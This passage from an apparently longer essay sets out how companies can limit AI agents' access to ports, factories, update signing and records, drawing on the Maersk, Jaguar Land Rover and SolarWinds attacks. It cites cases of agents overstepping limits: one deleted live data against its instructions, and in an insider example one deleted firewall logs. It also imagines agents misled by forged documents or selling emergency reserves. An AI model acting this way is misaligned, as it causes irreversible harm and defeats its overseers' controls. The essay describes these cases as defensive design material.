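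Port staff use dangerous-goods records to see which containers they must keep apart, and firefighters use them to find out what is burning. Agents could help find false declarations, such as cargo described as pool supplies that may be a bleaching chemical that can catch fire. The agent can flag the container, but a trained person should inspect the documents and change the record. An agent with write access might remove a hazard label because a forged document misled it, or to free a convenient storage space. The port should also print the list of dangerous goods every shift, since a fire may cut the power to its computers.

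An agent that manages stock can treat an emergency reserve as excess. For example, if a regional depot keeps 30 chlorine cylinders for ten water works, an agent told to cut storage costs might sell most of them because nobody has used them for a year. The depot should keep the reserve outside the stock that the agent can sell or move. In a shortage, the agent could calculate how long each works would last with a given number of cylinders, but a person should decide who receives them, partly because the works' own purchasing agents may request more than the works need. These decisions are rare and can usually wait an hour, so requiring human approval does little harm.

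### Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover

Keeping agents away from cranes and furnaces doesn't protect a company whose business systems fail, as the attacks on Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover showed. The Maersk attack came years before AI agents were in use, and nobody has publicly blamed one for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

In June 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and infected the shipping company Maersk. Maersk kept control of its ships, but its systems for booking, terminal gates and cargo information failed, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of information security, ordered the network shut down, which took six to eight hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

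Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to which systems. Each copied its data to the others so that any could serve as a backup (Bekker, 2018). This protected Maersk against the loss of a few servers, but NotPetya wiped every one that was connected. One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline.

Bekker places that server in Ghana, while Banks says it was in Lagos. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) may explain the discrepancy, because it reports that an employee from Ghana handed over the drive at an airport in Nigeria. Banks estimates that the surviving copy shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. Maersk reported a loss of $250m to $300m, including lost revenue. Banks has since put the cost at $700m excluding lost revenue, which is hard to reconcile with Maersk's figure.

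A power cut happened to keep one copy of Maersk's login data offline during the NotPetya attack. A company can do this deliberately by keeping two copies on disconnected drives and updating one of them each week, in turn. If malware strikes during an update, the other copy is only a week old. Staff also need an offline list of what each backup contains, since they could lose access to an online one, as Maersk did when its server was infected. An agent with administrator rights over every login server could do as much damage as NotPetya, so it should have no access to these drives.

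After a cyberattack in late August 2025, Jaguar Land Rover shut down its IT systems, which halted production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which estimates the cost of major cyberattacks in the UK, put the loss to the UK at £1.9bn, with a range of £1.6bn to £2.1bn, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Most of them were suppliers or dealers that had not been hacked themselves.

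That estimate is probably somewhat high. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed a steady recovery from 8 October until early January, but output returned to normal by mid-November, according to Eastern Eye's *Jaguar Land Rover production plunges 43 per cent following devastating cyber attack* (2026). In the model, a week without production cost Jaguar Land Rover £108m. If the recovery was steady but ended in mid-November, the company's losses would be about £400m lower, and its suppliers' losses would be lower too.

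Suppliers still had little warning of what would happen next. On 23 September, Jaguar Land Rover announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it was extending the pause by about a week, to 1 October. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and the government guaranteed a £1.5bn loan to the carmaker, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* (2026). The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now suspect Russian involvement.

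It is unclear whether the attackers reached the factories' control equipment. The Cyber Monitoring Centre thinks the restart in early October makes serious damage there unlikely. An air gap around the robots would therefore have done little good by itself, because a car factory also needs data on which cars to build and which parts are coming. Colonial Pipeline similarly depended on its office systems. A manufacturer could store the next two weeks' build schedule and parts orders offline every night. If it were confident that the factory's systems were uncompromised, it could then keep building cars and receiving parts while staff repaired the office network.

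### Why signing keys belong offline

NotPetya's first victims installed it as part of an update they trusted, and control equipment also depends on trusted updates. Where a PLC supports signed firmware, the software built into the device, an update usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer's build server turns engineers' source code into firmware.
2. A program calculates the firmware's fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the file.
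3. The manufacturer signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. The PLC calculates the fingerprint again, checks the signature with a matching public key, and rejects the firmware if the check fails.

Anyone who can use a manufacturer's secret signing key can make every PLC of that model accept a harmful program, so one intrusion at the manufacturer endangers every plant that uses the model. Air-gapped plants are at risk too, because their staff carry the same signed file in on a drive. Many manufacturers store the key in a device that never reveals it, but an agent that can send requests to the device can have a harmful program signed without copying the key. The device should therefore have no connection to any network.

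Keeping the signing key offline isn't enough, as the attack on SolarWinds shows, though AI agents didn't cause that attack either. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had added a backdoor to an Orion update while SolarWinds' own servers were building it. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual. The US government linked the intruders to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the update, and the White House later said the intruders had compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

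Staff with an offline key would have signed the same update, because they would have believed it was clean. A manufacturer also needs to build each update a second time, on a separate computer with different accounts, and have staff sign it only if the two builds have the same fingerprint. This takes engineering work, because even a time stamp can make two untampered builds differ. Comparing builds also doesn't detect a harmful change in the source code, so a person who understands the product has to review every change. That reviewer should ignore pressure from strangers, who may be invented identities like those in AISI's tests.

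Very little data has to cross the gap. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, so someone can carry it into the signing room on paper. Two people compare it with the approved release, sign it and bring the signature out. Agents can still look for flaws, write fixes and test them on copies of the code without any connection to the signing room or the computers that build the final release.

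Customers can also protect themselves, although no single measure works against every malicious update. The SolarWinds backdoor waited for instructions over the internet, so the intruders couldn't use it on a server with no outgoing connection, but NotPetya needed no instructions. Waiting two weeks to install updates would probably have protected a customer from NotPetya, which caused obvious damage within hours. It would not have helped against the SolarWinds backdoor, which nobody noticed for almost nine months.

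### The price of slower patches

Offline signing delays every patch, including urgent ones. Suppose the manufacturer with 2,000 customers issues two urgent patches a year, each for a flaw that attackers are already using to break into four plants a day. If offline signing adds a day to each patch, attackers break into eight more plants a year. At £100,000 per plant, the delay costs £800,000 a year.

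A malicious update that reached all 2,000 plants would cost £200m at the same rate. Offline signing is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly probability of such an update by more than:

£800,000 ÷ £200m = 0.4 percentage points

If the manufacturer pays its signing staff to be on call, it might cut the delay to three hours. The extra intrusions would then cost £100,000 a year, and the break-even point would fall to 0.05 points, before counting the cost of the on-call staff. The delay may cost less than this, because many plants wait for a planned shutdown before they install anything. During the delay, the manufacturer can publish a workaround that needs no signature, such as a port to block.

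The manufacturer shouldn't create an emergency procedure that skips the offline check. An attacker, or an agent under pressure to release a fix, could falsely claim an emergency.

### Update servers, remote support and cloud consoles

A plant's update server sends approved software to many machines. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, a company gives an agent broad permission to install patches, and a malicious insider asks it to install one and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. A plant can instead let an agent compare installed versions with manufacturers' notices and recommend what to install first. Staff then test the update on a spare controller before installing it elsewhere.

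Vendors' remote-support platforms are dangerous because one vendor may be connected to hundreds of plants. The NCSC recommends that a plant route all its vendors through one central gateway instead of giving each vendor its own connection. It also advises operators to consider how a supplier protects its development and maintenance systems and how it handles customers' designs. The vendor's agents can work from a copy of the plant's diagnostic data. For a repair, plant staff should open a session for a named technician, and the contract should forbid the technician from running an agent during the session.

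Staff also need a reliable way to confirm the technician's identity. Help Net Security reports that one in five respondents to the 2026 SANS survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at plant staff. Plants often approve after-hours remote access by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so staff should end the call and ring back on a number they already have.

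A cloud console lets one person change settings at many sites. The fictional grid's limit of nine batteries per agent fails if the agent uses an administrator account that reaches all 40. The agent needs its own account, restricted to nine batteries, without permission to add more. People also make mistakes with consoles, so the operator should apply new settings to four batteries first and to the others a day later. Nobody should be able to change the batteries' local limits from the console.

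### Can a factory prove what it shipped?

It can be expensive to resolve the problem Eurasia Review raises, in which machines work but their records can't be trusted. Suppose a factory hardens 2,000 steel brake parts a day in a furnace that holds 500 at a time, then discovers that an agent could have changed the furnace records for 12 days. That puts 24,000 parts from 48 furnace loads in doubt. If inspectors test 300 random parts and all of them pass, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. But nearly 240 brake parts could still be faulty, which is too many to put in cars.

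The inspectors can do better by testing two parts from each load. Parts from the same load went through the same heat, so 96 tests check all 48 loads. If the furnace heats unevenly, the two parts should come from its hottest and coldest corners. This only works if staff still know which load each part came from, so the factory should stamp the load number on the metal.

An independent temperature recorder could save most of that work. It needs its own sensor in the furnace and its own memory, and neither the agent nor the furnace controller should be able to write to it. Staff could then compare 48 temperature curves with the specification and probably ship most of the parts the same day.

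The factory can also make its other records tamper-evident. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the previous one, and every evening the factory sends the latest fingerprint to its customer. If anyone changes an old record, the fingerprints no longer match. This method doesn't detect a reading that was false when the factory recorded it, so the factory still needs the separate sensor.

Instructions alone don't keep an agent from damaging records. Crowell & Moring describes a technology company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, although its instructions forbade destructive commands. The agent's account should have no permission to change or delete production and inspection records. The agent can still work from a copy, for example to trace which customers received parts from a suspect load.

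Eurasia Review recommends that buyers and suppliers agree beforehand which batches to hold after an incident and who can release them. It also suggests that large customers help small suppliers with testing. Both ideas are sensible, since the buyer decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Verdicts

These verdicts are judgements from applying the nine steps, not legal requirements.

| Asset | Access level for agents | Reason |
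|---|---|---|
| Quotes, bookings and shipment tracking | Checked commands | Agents bring measurable gains here, and staff can correct most mistakes |
| Release of containers | Advice carried out by a person | The company may not get a container back |
| Routine purchasing | Checked commands, with limits on quantity and supplier; advice above them | Fixed limits cap the loss |
| Suppliers' bank details | No connection | One change can redirect every payment |
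| Port and warehouse planning | Checked commands | Cranes and robots enforce their own limits |
| Crane interlocks, robot safety zones and emergency stops | Data out only | They protect people when the plan is wrong |
| Container weights | Data out only | False weights can make a ship unstable |
| Train planning | Advice carried out by a person | The interlocking may not protect people on the track |
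| Rail interlockings, line blocks and speed limits | Data out only | A wrong change could cause a collision or kill track workers |
| Cold-store setpoints | Checked commands if staff can respond in time | Fixed limits and a separate alarm contain the harm |
| Dangerous-goods records | Advice carried out by a person | Firefighters and port staff rely on them |
| Emergency stock | Advice carried out by a person | An agent may treat a reserve as waste |
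| Offline copies of login data | No connection | They may be the only way to rebuild the network |
| Signing keys, release builds and approval of updates | No connection | One compromise can reach every customer |
| Plant update servers | Data out only; staff may act on an agent's advice | One command can change many machines |
| Vendor remote-support platforms | Data out only | One vendor may reach hundreds of plants |
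| Cloud consoles for many sites | Data out only; checked commands for a group small enough to lose | One mistake can affect every site at once |
| Temperature, production and inspection records | Data out only | The company needs them to prove what it shipped |
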